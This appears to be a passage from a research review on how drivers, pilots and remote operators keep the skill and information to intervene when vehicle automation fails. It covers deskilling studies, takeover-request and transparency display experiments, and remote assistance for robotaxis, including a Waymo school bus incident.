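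The researchers also secretly switched off the failure warnings and made one altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Five of those 12 never checked the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots lose their thinking skills unless they follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but a wandering mind could also cause errors at the time without any lasting loss of skill.

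A more basic limit is that the experiment could identify which skills were weak, but not how good the same pilots had been ten years earlier. The researchers tested each pilot only once, at an airport most of the pilots didn't know, with a copilot instructed not to offer the usual help.

### How much do drivers lose?

Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues (2016) addressed whether drivers lose skill when the car drives in *You never forget how to drive*. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) later reported an online study in which the initial learning of skills outweighed their later loss. If this holds, how well people learned to drive may matter more than how long ago they last drove.

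Alexander Meschtscherjakov, one of Trösterer's co-authors, described related surveys in *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, a scilog interview published by the Austrian Science Fund. People who hadn't driven for a while felt fairly confident about obeying traffic rules but less sure of their physical skills. They felt uneasy about overtaking a lorry, for example.

This looks like the opposite of the result for pilots, whose manual skills held up better than their thinking, but the two are hard to compare because the pilots took a test and the drivers rated themselves. A driver notices when her steering feels clumsy beside a lorry, but she may not notice a hazard she missed. Knowing the rules is also only a small part of judgement. The drivers had also stopped driving, which is different from supervising a car every day.

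A direct test would measure drivers' skill, let them use automation for a year or more, and then measure it again. The AAA Foundation, a US road safety research body, tested drivers before and after six to eight weeks with a Level 2 car, but it was studying workload, and that period is too short to reveal a slow loss. Mbelekani and Bengler surveyed Level 2 users online about their driving skills over long-term use, but a survey depends on people noticing the decline of a skill they seldom use. The case for long-term loss in drivers therefore rests mostly on the comparison with pilots and on drivers' beliefs about their own skills.

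Weißgerber, Grattenthaler and Hoffmann (2019) reviewed the literature and consulted driving instructors, researchers and experienced drivers for *Einfluss zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung auf Fahrkompetenz und Fahrkompetenzerwerb*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. They expected physical driving skills to deteriorate at different rates with different systems, and thought it unclear how far drivers could recover them.

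Even a small loss of handling skill could matter more in a car than in an airliner, because a pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to adjust to flying by hand, while the driver at the cones has only seconds.

### People who never had the skill

Casner and colleagues point out that their reassuring result about pilots' hand-flying skills applies only to people who had already mastered the controls. Bainbridge had a similar worry about industrial plants in 1983. The people supervising the new automation were former manual operators who still relied on their old skills, and their successors would not have those skills.

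Weißgerber and colleagues warn that learners and novices who drive only with continuous automation may never acquire driving skill. They think simpler Level 1 features, such as adaptive cruise control or parking assistance, could still help by reducing the overload of the first lessons and letting a learner take on the driving task bit by bit. But learners often find a system's additional demands too much, so it is unclear how much Level 2 and Level 3 driving a course should include. A sensible rule would be to require learners to drive competently without automation first, a skill they also need when taking over from the car.

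Remote assistants may seldom drive the cars they advise. Their job requires judgement but not vehicle handling. Bainbridge argued that such knowledge develops only through use together with feedback on how well it worked, so answering questions about traffic all day may not be enough practice on its own. An assistant who wrongly answers that a school bus's lights are off learns from the mistake only if someone tells her about it. Companies could provide this feedback fairly cheaply by showing assistants what the car did after each answer.

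### What a display can keep in practice

A display could help a driver keep using her hazard perception and her knowledge of the system, though it can't give her practice in physically controlling the car. If the car shows early that it plans to merge behind a van, for example, she can compare that plan with what she would have done. Over hundreds of trips, she would learn where the car's choices tend to differ from her own.

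Casner and colleagues suggested more active monitoring of this kind as one remedy for pilots, but they questioned whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge expected that operators would not watch a screen if failure was very unlikely, and noted that people who have to write down readings can do so without noticing what the numbers are.

A clear display can even contribute to the loss of a skill. The pilots' flight computer had a map that showed the aircraft's position relative to the planned route. The map was a good example of transparency, and it spared pilots the work of tracking their position themselves. Without it, many lost track of where they were. Similarly, a driver whose car alerts her to every approaching van may stop checking her mirrors.

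The wording of the display might affect how well drivers keep their skill. "Check left" makes the driver look and judge the gap herself, which is better for her skill when there is time. With only four seconds left, she may need "safe to merge" instead, so that she doesn't have to judge the gap.

### Practice by hand and in simulators

One way to maintain driving skill is to keep driving by hand. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that seemed unrealistic, practise in a simulator. Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues (2017), in *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling*, interviewed three pilots to see what drivers could learn from aviation, where pilots must fly a certain number of hours by hand. Meschtscherjakov told scilog that a points game could reward people for driving by hand at night or in heavy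 rain. He doubted that drivers would accept required practice as readily as pilots do, since pilots fly for a living.

Practising on public roads also puts the driver and other people at risk. Suppose that driving by hand causes one more crash per million kilometres than the automation does. A driver who practises for 500 kilometres a year then adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash each year. If she faces one dangerous takeover a year, the practice is worthwhile if it cuts her chance of crashing in that takeover by more than 1 in 2,000, which seems easy. If she faces one every 50 years, it has to cut that chance by more than 1 in 40, which is much less certain. So the case for practising on the road weakens as the automation improves, even though skills fade more. Rewarding drivers for trips in heavy rain would add to the risk, although those may be the conditions in which they most need the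 practice.

A simulator avoids this risk and can present failures that a driver might not meet in years on the road. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that training fast, accurate reactions required an expensive, realistic one. The thinking skills that suffered most in the pilots are therefore also the cheaper ones to train. Casner and colleagues saw promise in computer-based simulators for these skills.

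The training has to include surprises. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better in Casner and colleagues' failure tests than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Trainers can't simulate a fault that no one has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Even one surprise may help, since drivers in Young's simulator study were much more likely to respond to their second automation failure than to their first. Some of that gain must have come from expecting another failure soon, and the gain may not last until a real failure months later.

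Employers can schedule these sessions for test drivers and remote staff, as airlines do for pilots. Private owners have no employer to schedule practice, and many may get most of theirs on the drive from home to the motorway.

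## Which displays and explanations help people to intervene?

A display can warn a driver earlier that she will have to take the wheel, though it can't give her practice at driving. The evidence is strongest for early warning. Some evidence also suggests that drivers take over more smoothly when the takeover request shows where the other traffic is. Displays that reveal more about the automation often make people trust it more, but there is much less evidence that they help people take over in time, and researchers have rarely counted crashes.

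### Which mode is active?

The simplest thing a display can show is which function is on. Without this information, a driver may believe the car is steering when neither the car nor the driver is.

*Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Munich, reports that some people in a driving simulator thought they had switched on the Level 2 system when it was only on standby. Neither they nor the system steered, and the car drifted a long way from the centre of the lane.

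Adding symbols doesn't necessarily prevent this. In an online survey using dashboards from cars on the market, Liu asked people which icons they had relied on. One dashboard had an icon for adaptive cruise control that stayed lit after the Level 2 system came on. Some people thought it meant the Level 2 system was active. Others found it confusing and thought they had failed to switch the system on. The icon was accurate, but people needed to know about the steering, and it gave no information about that.

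Drivers in a simulator compared three dashboard designs and rated the clearest one easiest to understand and least demanding. Their heart rhythms and skin responses were consistent with these ratings, but brain recordings in another experiment showed no significant difference. These results are about understanding and effort, so they don't show how much a clearer dashboard improves takeovers.

A clear mode display is still worth having, because the driver can read it in one glance and it prevents a dangerous mistake. But it doesn't show the Level 2 driver approaching the cones whether the car has detected them.

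### A gauge of the automation's reliability

A continuous gauge of the automation's reliability can prompt the driver to look up before anything goes wrong. Helldin and colleagues (2013) designed one with seven bars that disappear as the automation becomes less reliable, and a marker for the level at which the driver should expect trouble. In simulated snow, drivers with the gauge took over faster than drivers without it, although they spent less time watching the road. They also trusted the car less, which was appropriate because its automation worked poorly in snow.

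In *Human Automation Coordination*, a thesis from Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared the same gauge with a takeover request. The 36 participants were aged 25 to 30 and had never used adaptive cruise control or automatic steering. They drove a simulator that had both, with a task on a tablet to distract them. Six seconds before the automation failed, 19 of them received the takeover request, which was an icon and a beep. The other 17 had the gauge, which dropped below its marker at the same point, with the same beep. Everyone also drove without a display.

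The table gives the results for failures on a straight road with no outward sign of trouble. The times are relative to the same group's drives without a display.

| | Takeover request | Reliability gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel sooner by | 5.0 s | 6.3 s |
| Took over sooner by | 1.8 s | 3.9 s |
| Took over before the failure | 41% | 82% |

Without a display, nobody took over before these failures. At junctions, where drivers could see the difficulty coming, they again took over earlier with the gauge than with the request, by 1.8 seconds, and steered more smoothly.

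The bars began to fall before the beep, so drivers with the gauge had longer notice, and an earlier takeover request might have done just as well. Drivers' ratings of their trust, awareness and workload didn't differ between the two displays, and the gauge didn't significantly raise self-rated awareness compared with no display, so it seems to have worked mainly as an early alarm. The failures were also harmless, and drivers had practised them beforehand, so waiting to see what happened carried little risk.

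A bigger limitation is that the researcher had programmed the failures, so the gauge could fall in time to warn of each one. In a real car, a gauge can reflect conditions that the makers know are difficult, such as snow, roadworks or speeds too high for the cruise control to slow for a stationary vehicle. It can't fall in response to an error when the software misreads an object with high confidence.

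Drivers may also dislike a display that helps them. Liu summarises an experiment by Kunze and colleagues (2019) in which drivers with an uncertainty display had better situation awareness, kept further from a collision when they took over, and swerved less sharply. They also trusted the car more, but they had to keep glancing at the display, reported more mental demand, and felt uneasy and frustrated. Owners who feel this way will probably switch the display off if they can.

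### Detected objects and the planned path

Another option is to show the car's picture of the road, with a box around each object it has detected and a line marking the car's planned path. If an object has no box, the car has not detected it.

Earlier work gave mixed results. Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), as cited by Avetisyan and colleagues, found that marking traffic and the car's next moves in augmented reality raised trust and acceptance. Liu describes a study of a car's navigation system by Maarten Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in which extra layers of information also raised trust and acceptance, but situation awareness fell.

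The experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* tested displays of this kind on silent failures, where they should matter most. The researchers divided 48 drivers into four groups, and a simulated head-up display overlaid the view of the road with one of the following:

- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds
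- both
- nothing.

Each driver faced six hazards, including roadworks and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The automation failed at each one and gave no warning. Either the boxes left out the hazard or the green line ran straight through it.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale that ran up to 7. They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line. But the combination raised trust the most, by about 21 points in scores that ranged from 0 to 91, while the line alone raised it by about 16.

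The rise in trust is strange, because these drivers had just watched the car plan a route into a hazard. They may have trusted it more because it showed them the mistake. If not, the green line made the car seem competent to them even though it was failing.

None of the displays had a significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. The researchers found an indirect link through awareness, since the displays raised it and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, knowing how it had ended, and those who had just avoided a pedestrian may well have rated themselves as more alert because of it. The lack of a significant overall effect isn't strong evidence against the displays, because with groups this small the experiment had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

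Darkness and hidden hazards made a clearer difference. Drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something hid the hazard at first.

The measure of success was also generous, since any firm movement of the wheel or brake before the collision counted. The simulator then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the collision. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so some of those successes would probably have been crashes.

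### Explaining what the car is doing and why

Explanations can tell the driver why the car is doing something when she couldn't work it out from the road. Koo and colleagues (2015), as described by Avetisyan and colleagues, had a car brake suddenly by itself to avoid an obstacle and varied the message drivers received just before. A message that gave only the action ("the car is braking") made people drive worse, because they tried to take back control without knowing why the car had acted. A message that gave only the reason ("obstacle ahead") improved understanding, trust and performance. Giving both led to the safest driving but also the highest mental load.

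The lesson about "the car is braking" probably applies beyond this experiment. A driver can already feel the braking, so the words only draw her attention to something alarming. The car in this experiment was also right to brake, so the explanation helped drivers to leave it alone. Helping them to overrule a car when it is wrong is a different task, and it is harder to test.

Avetisyan and colleagues based explanations on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and showed them to 340 people in online videos of automated driving. In one scene, the shortest explanation was that the car had detected a running pedestrian. A longer one added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the longest added that there was a 90 per cent risk of hitting him. The videos then paused, and viewers answered questions about the scene.

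All three versions produced better answers than no explanation, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The middle version produced the most trust, and more mental workload than no explanation, perhaps because viewers worked harder to interpret the scene. Adding the forecast had no measurable effect, and Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that viewers had already worked it out from the pedestrian's intention.

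These awareness scores should be interpreted with some caution. If a caption mentions a pedestrian and the test asks which road user was in front of the car, a viewer can get the right answer from the caption. Also, nobody in the experiment had to drive or interrupt another activity, such as reading.

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested spoken explanations on 30 drivers in a simulator. One voice assistant announced an event and the reason for it together. Another announced the event and gave the reason only when the driver asked. In half the conditions the information was always accurate, and in the other half only about two-thirds of it was. Drivers found the second assistant more natural and felt that it responded faster. But they took over sooner when the information was always accurate, whichever assistant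 they had.

### What a takeover request should contain

Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, put explanations into the takeover request itself. In a scenario similar to the lane closure in the running example, roadworks blocked the middle lane of a three-lane road, and 40 drivers had to brake and pass on one side. The request was a plain alert, an arrow towards the safer lane, or a signal showing on which side a car was approaching from behind. It came on a screen, through seat vibrations, or both.

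Drivers reacted fastest when warned through the screen and seat together, taking 1.38 seconds, compared with about 1.6 for either alone. They also reacted faster to the plain alert (1.45 seconds) than to the signal about the other car (1.58) or the arrow (1.61). But when the screen and seat were used together, driving was roughest after the plain alert, with peak acceleration averaging 9.1 m/s², compared with 8.1 after the arrow and 7.6 after the signal about the other car.

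The benefit depended on how the message was delivered. Across all delivery methods, the message's content made no significant difference to peak acceleration, and drivers who got the arrow through the seat alone took nearly three seconds to start steering. They had only just learned the vibration patterns, so car owners might do better with practice. Half the participants wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, and this had no significant effect. That is encouraging for drivers who are deaf or listening to music, but a small difference could go undetected in a group of 20 people, and no participant had reported hearing loss.

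### Asking the driver to look before she has to act

A monitoring request tells the driver to watch the road because she may have to take over soon. The car can issue one when it is uncertain but does not yet have to hand back control. If she doesn't have to take over, she can return to what she was doing, such as reading.

Lu and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with 41 drivers in a simulator. The monitoring request came 12 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian crossing, and a takeover request followed seven seconds later if anyone was crossing. In another drive, drivers got only the takeover request, five seconds before a possible collision. With the monitoring request, they looked up, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer time to collision. They also reported less workload and more trust. As with the Toronto gauge, part of the benefit must come from the extra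 notice. But the monitoring request also prompted drivers to use that time to watch the road, and the car didn't have to predict its own failure to issue it.

Using both requests showed a weakness in a further drive, where the monitoring request came but the takeover request didn't. Drivers responded later and with less margin, even though they had been told to watch. They seem to have learned to expect a second signal in a real emergency. A car that uses both requests therefore has to issue the takeover request very reliably, or make clear to drivers that it may never come.

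A takeover request also has to appear where the driver is looking. Head-up displays on the windscreen keep drivers' eyes near the road, but a driver absorbed in her phone may not notice them. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) ran two simulator studies, one on where the request appears (29 people) and one on how much notice it gives (37 people, with 4, 8 or 12 seconds). They recommend adapting both to the situation, for example by using a head-up display and longer notice for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and a lower screen and shorter notice for hazards in simple surroundings. Shorter notice of a hazard is hard to accept as a general rule, given how long drivers need to judge the speed of other cars.

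### Does transparency help outside the car?

The wider evidence is more favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparent automation in safety-critical work. When people supervised the automation or responded to its proposals, transparency had promising effects on awareness and performance without adding to workload.

Taylor and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the same review that transparency improves awareness up to a point, after which more information reduces both awareness and performance. When time is short, people who see a system's reasoning as well as its plan and forecast trust the system more than people who see only the plan and forecast, but they have less awareness and perform worse. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an operator in a hurry can do without the reasoning.

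Much of this research studies tasks other than driving, such as recognising targets. Taylor and colleagues cite four studies as evidence of better performance with more transparent systems, though, and three of them concern driving (Helldin et al., Koo et al. and Shull et al.). Operators who have time to consider a proposal have an easier task than a driver with a few seconds, so the favourable results probably apply better to a remote assistant whose car has already stopped.

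### How displays do harm

Every display takes attention from something else. In a study that Taylor and colleagues cite, extra spoken messages about a car's collision avoidance system cancelled the benefit of making the system highly reliable, because drivers had too much to take in. A full display can also make it harder to notice an object the car has missed. If a car marks 30 objects on a city street but misses one, the driver has to find the unmarked object among the marked ones.

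The harm from false alarms builds up slowly. Suppose a driver needs to intervene once every 5,000 km, and her car always warns her when she does, but also gives one false warning every 100 km. She gets 50 false warnings for each real one. If she ignores them all, she is right 98 per cent of the time, but she misses every real warning. The experiments here provide little evidence about this problem. In the one by Chu and colleagues, for instance, every request was valid.

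Correct information can also come too late. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, a seven-word message takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 47 metres. The driver can look up at the first word, but if the important word comes last, she has lost most of the short time she has to respond. An explanation after the event can still be useful. Avetisyan and colleagues report that Körber and colleagues (2018) found that explaining takeover requests afterwards improved drivers' understanding of the system.

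The most worrying harm comes from displays that people like. A smooth animation of the surrounding traffic shows what the car has detected, but drivers can easily take it as evidence that the car has detected everything. A driver who checks the animation instead of the road would then miss whatever the sensors miss. In an old target-recognition experiment that Taylor and colleagues cite, a more transparent assistant led to the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable. The likely reason is that people who could see its reasoning stopped checking its answers.

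### One lane closure, three displays

The options differ most clearly when applied to the same event, such as the closed lane described earlier. In the first case, the car has detected the closure and is still travelling at 60 km/h.

| | What she can perceive | What she can understand | What she can project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alarm | That something is wrong | Nothing more until she has looked at the road | That she may have to drive |
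| "Lane closed ahead, I may not cope" | That there is a closure in front | Why she may have to take over | That the car may not get past, but not what it will try |
| Full sensor view | The cones, officer and van, if the car has detected them | Whether the car's picture matches the road | The planned path, and whether it crosses the cones or the van's lane |

The alarm gets the Level 3 driver with a book to look up soonest. The experiment by Chu and colleagues suggests that adding meaning would delay her by about 0.13 seconds on average, or two metres at this speed. Knowing where to look is worth that delay. But the message leaves out the van, which she will find hardest to judge. "Lane closed, van on left" would be shorter and more useful. The full sensor view doesn't help her until something makes her look at it, and once she has looked up, the windscreen usually gives her a better view.

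The Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and can see the cones, so the alarm and the message mostly repeat what she knows. They also show whether she can leave the cones to the car, but she could see that sooner from a display of the car's planned path. If the line bends left behind the van, she can let the car continue, but if it runs straight through the cones, she should brake.

Now suppose the car has missed the cones. The alarm doesn't sound and the message doesn't appear, because both depend on the car detecting the problem. Only the sensor view changes. It shows an open lane and a path straight through it, which doesn't match the road in front of her.

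The best argument for the fuller display is that it shows the driver that the car isn't going to respond to the cones, a sign that the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track never got. The main difficulty is that it doesn't show her the cones, so she can notice the contradiction only if she has seen them herself.

A sensible design for this closure would therefore depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, the car should keep its planned path visible near the driver's line of sight, with little else on the display. At Level 3, it should stay quiet during the drive and issue a monitoring request when it becomes uncertain. Its takeover request should name the closure and the nearest threat. No experiment described here has tested either combination as a whole.

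### What a good test would measure

Liu proposes a standard way to score how well people understand a dashboard. Each person looks at it until they think they have understood it, and then answers questions about the state of the car. For a Level 2 system, there are five:

- Is it controlling the speed?
- Is it steering?
- Has it detected the vehicle in front?
- Has it detected the lane markings?
- Could the driver switch on combined steering and speed control now?

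Someone who doesn't think they have understood the display scores 0. For everyone else, the score is *A*(1 − *t*/*m*), where *A* is how well they really understood it, *t* is how long they took to feel they understood it, and *m* is the maximum time. If *A* is the share of correct answers and *m* is 20 seconds, a person who feels they understand after 6 seconds and answers four out of five questions correctly scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

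The method is especially useful because it measures how well people understand a display rather than how informed they feel. A dashboard that people like but misread gets a low *A*, even though it would do well in a satisfaction survey. But the formula can reward speed over accuracy. With the same maximum, someone who gets three answers right after 2 seconds scores 0.54, and someone who gets all five right after 10 seconds scores 0.50. If one of the faster person's mistakes is about whether the car is steering, she is the more dangerous driver despite her higher score. A safer rule would set a pass mark for the critical questions and compare speed only among displays that meet it.

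The five questions also cover only the car's present state. To test whether a display helps drivers intervene, researchers would have to add questions about what the car is about to do and whether the driver should let it. The method allows such additions, since Liu expects the questions to vary with the level of automation.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that people can use what they have understood while the car is moving. To test that, a study has to put drivers through four kinds of event: the automation fails with a warning, fails without one, gives a false alarm, or copes by itself. The last kind matters because a display that made people take over needlessly would still produce fast takeover times. *From Awareness to Intent* counted takeovers outside the hazards as errors, which is a good start. Displays being compared should also give the same amount of notice, so that the comparison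 is about their content.

Researchers should measure where the driver looked, what she could report about the traffic when the simulation paused, when she acted, how hard she braked or swerved, and whether she hit anything. They should also record how much she trusted the automation, so they can compare her trust with its performance.

Crashes are the hardest outcome to measure because detecting a difference requires so many drivers. If a display reduced the share of drivers who crash in a test event from 10 to 5 per cent, an experiment would need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each driver meets the event once. The 2026 study of silent failures had 12 drivers for each type of display, although each driver met six events. Repeating the event is easier than recruiting more drivers, but they soon learn to expect it,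 and much of the danger on the road comes from surprise.

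## What can a remote operator see, and is it enough?

Unlike a driver, who can check her dashboard against the view through the windscreen, a remote operator has only the display. If it leaves something out, she may have no other way to notice. The pictures from a stopped car are probably good enough to answer most of the questions it sends. But at least twice, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a red light, and the car acted on it.

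### How a car asks for help

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) is a study of remote assistance done for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The researchers visited operations centres and compared them with centres in fields such as aviation.

1. The car meets something it can't resolve, such as a double-parked van, and stops.
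2. It sends a question to an operations centre, with pictures of the scene and sometimes a proposed plan.
3. A remote assistant looks at the pictures and answers.
4. The car checks the answer against its own sensor data, and accepts or rejects it.
5. The car drives on, and the assistant takes the next call.

Rudin and colleagues call it an approval when the assistant chooses among options the software has generated, such as a route around the van. It is an input when she supplies the answer herself, for instance by drawing the route or naming an object in the road. She can also start the exchange by telling a moving car to stop safely.

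Little public information exists about what remote operators see. Waymo's agents get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors pick up, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, a second-hand account of a company blog post. Motional, another robotaxi company, told a US senator in a 2026 letter that it gives its agents the outside cameras and sensors but no view of the cabin.

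She also starts each call without any background. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond to individual requests and don't monitor any car continuously. An agent who has just finished a call about roadworks in Phoenix might next see a junction in Austin. Like a Level 3 driver looking up from a book, she has to work out what is happening, but the car has usually stopped, so she has time to look.

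The questions may also be getting harder. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, because its cars can now get round them. The remaining questions are presumably odder on average, the same pattern Bainbridge saw in industrial plants.

Remote agents sometimes have to do more than answer a car's question. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Before sending a car forward after a crash, an agent has to know that nobody is under it or right beside it. In this case, the girl had walked to the kerb. A robotaxi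 run by Cruise, a former competitor, once dragged a woman trapped underneath it after moving without waiting for remote help.

### What Tesla's remote staff can do

Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can also drive the car themselves, taking control remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on his 2026 inquiry into seven companies.

Remote assistants and remote drivers need different information. An assistant who reports that a lane is closed can be a few seconds out of date without much harm, because the car still finds its own way past. A remote driver has to see the gap between the bumper and the cone as it closes, and she can't feel a bump or hear where a horn is coming from. If the picture freezes, she is steering by outdated information unless the car takes over or stops.

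One advantage of remote driving is that the operator chooses the path herself, so she doesn't have to guess what the software will do with her answer.

### The school bus in Austin

The clearest example of a wrong answer is the Austin school bus case mentioned earlier, which happened at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB used video to help reconstruct the order of events. An empty Waymo car was heading east on a street with two through-lanes each way. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.

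The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none hit anyone.

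The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't establish what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong. It happened in daylight and clear weather, so darkness and rain can't explain the error. The three cars travelling between the bus and the Waymo could have briefly blocked the cameras' view. A strobing light is also off part of the time, so a still image might have caught it unlit. Or the agent may have seen other drivers going past and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. These are only guesses, and the agent may have had a good view.

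A firm answer probably won't come soon. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also warned against guessing the cause before the investigators find it.

Waymo later explained the wider run of school bus violations in a filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release had changed how its cars predicted what others would do. Some cars had then moved off too early the previous autumn because they calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and needed to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

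The January case happened after the fix and seems to have had a different immediate cause, because this car stayed stopped until an agent answered its question. The fix was meant to keep a car stopped for a bus whose signals are on, but it may not apply if the software accepts an agent's answer that the signals are off.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, and its findings may show how many involved a remote agent.

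Waymo points out that none of the cars hit anyone. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. The agent's answer was wrong even if Waymo is right about the average.

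### What a yes-or-no question hides

The question to the agent was short, which helps someone who has to answer quickly, and it showed her where the car's system was uncertain. But it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" is the right answer if either part is false, so it doesn't show which part she rejected.

The wording also left out what the car would do next (projection, in Chen and colleagues' model). Adding "If you answer No, the car will drive past the bus" would have made the consequence clear. The NTSB doesn't describe the rest of the screen, so the agent may have had this information elsewhere, or a button for "can't tell".

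The right remedy depends on what went wrong.

| Possible reason for the wrong answer | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Passing cars hid the bus, or a picture caught the lights between flashes | A replay of the last ten seconds, or another camera |
| The agent misread the question | Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms |
| The agent couldn't tell and guessed | A "can't tell" button that keeps the car waiting |
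| The agent chose the wrong button | A screen that shows what the car is about to do, with time to cancel |

Only the first row describes a lack of information about the road. In the other cases, a sharper picture would have changed nothing.

The car also has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Waiting needlessly behind a bus wastes a minute or two, while passing one that is loading could kill a child. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the first, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are on is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the car's estimate of that chance is 50 per cent before the agent answers, and agents are right 99 per cent of the time. One "No" lowers it only to 1 in 100, so the car should stay where it is.

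A second "No" from another agent would bring the chance down to about 1 in 10,000 if the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures, in which a van could be hiding the lights. Still, a second opinion would add little work if companies reserved it for the few questions where one wrong answer is dangerous.

### What seven companies told the senator

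On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office is openly critical of the industry, but much of the office's report consists of the companies' own answers.

Every company refused to say how often its staff help the cars. May Mobility argued that the rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that numbers from different companies aren't comparable. That is partly fair, because clicking to approve a route and working out a path through a crash scene would each count as one session. But companies could publish the numbers by type of call, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff.

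Publishing only the total number of requests for help could backfire, though. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warned that counting requests harms safety if it pressures a company to reduce them, because a car that requests help less often may be guessing more. It would be better to also publish how long the requests took and how many answers were wrong.

Waymo was the only company with staff abroad. About half of its remote workers are overseas, and they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) places its four centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. According to the same report, only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. However, an agent's ordinary answer can also lead a stopped car to start moving if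 the car accepts it.

Markey's office reasonably asked whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error. A licence test checks whether someone knows the rule about school buses, but the agent may have known the rule and been wrong about the lights.

### How much does the delay matter?

Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the operations centre. The table adds how far a car would go in that time at Tesla's speed limit for remote driving and at motorway speed.

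| One-way delay | Milliseconds | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual (upper end) | 140 | 0.6 m | 4.4 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | 0.7 m | 4.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.9 m | 6.3 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | 1.1 m | 7.8 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | 1.3 m | 9.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 1.5 m | 10.4 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 2.2 m | 15.6 m |

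Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. Tesla's omission matters more because its operators can drive the car remotely, which is when latency is most dangerous. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a latency limit for remote assistance.

The network delays both the picture sent to a remote driver and the command she sends back. Suppose each trip takes 250 milliseconds, she needs one second to react, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 mph, the car stops about 8 metres after a hazard appears, and the network delay accounts for just over 2 of those metres. At 70 mph, it needs about 129 metres. A 10 mph limit therefore makes sense, though 8 metres is still a long way if a child steps out from between parked cars.

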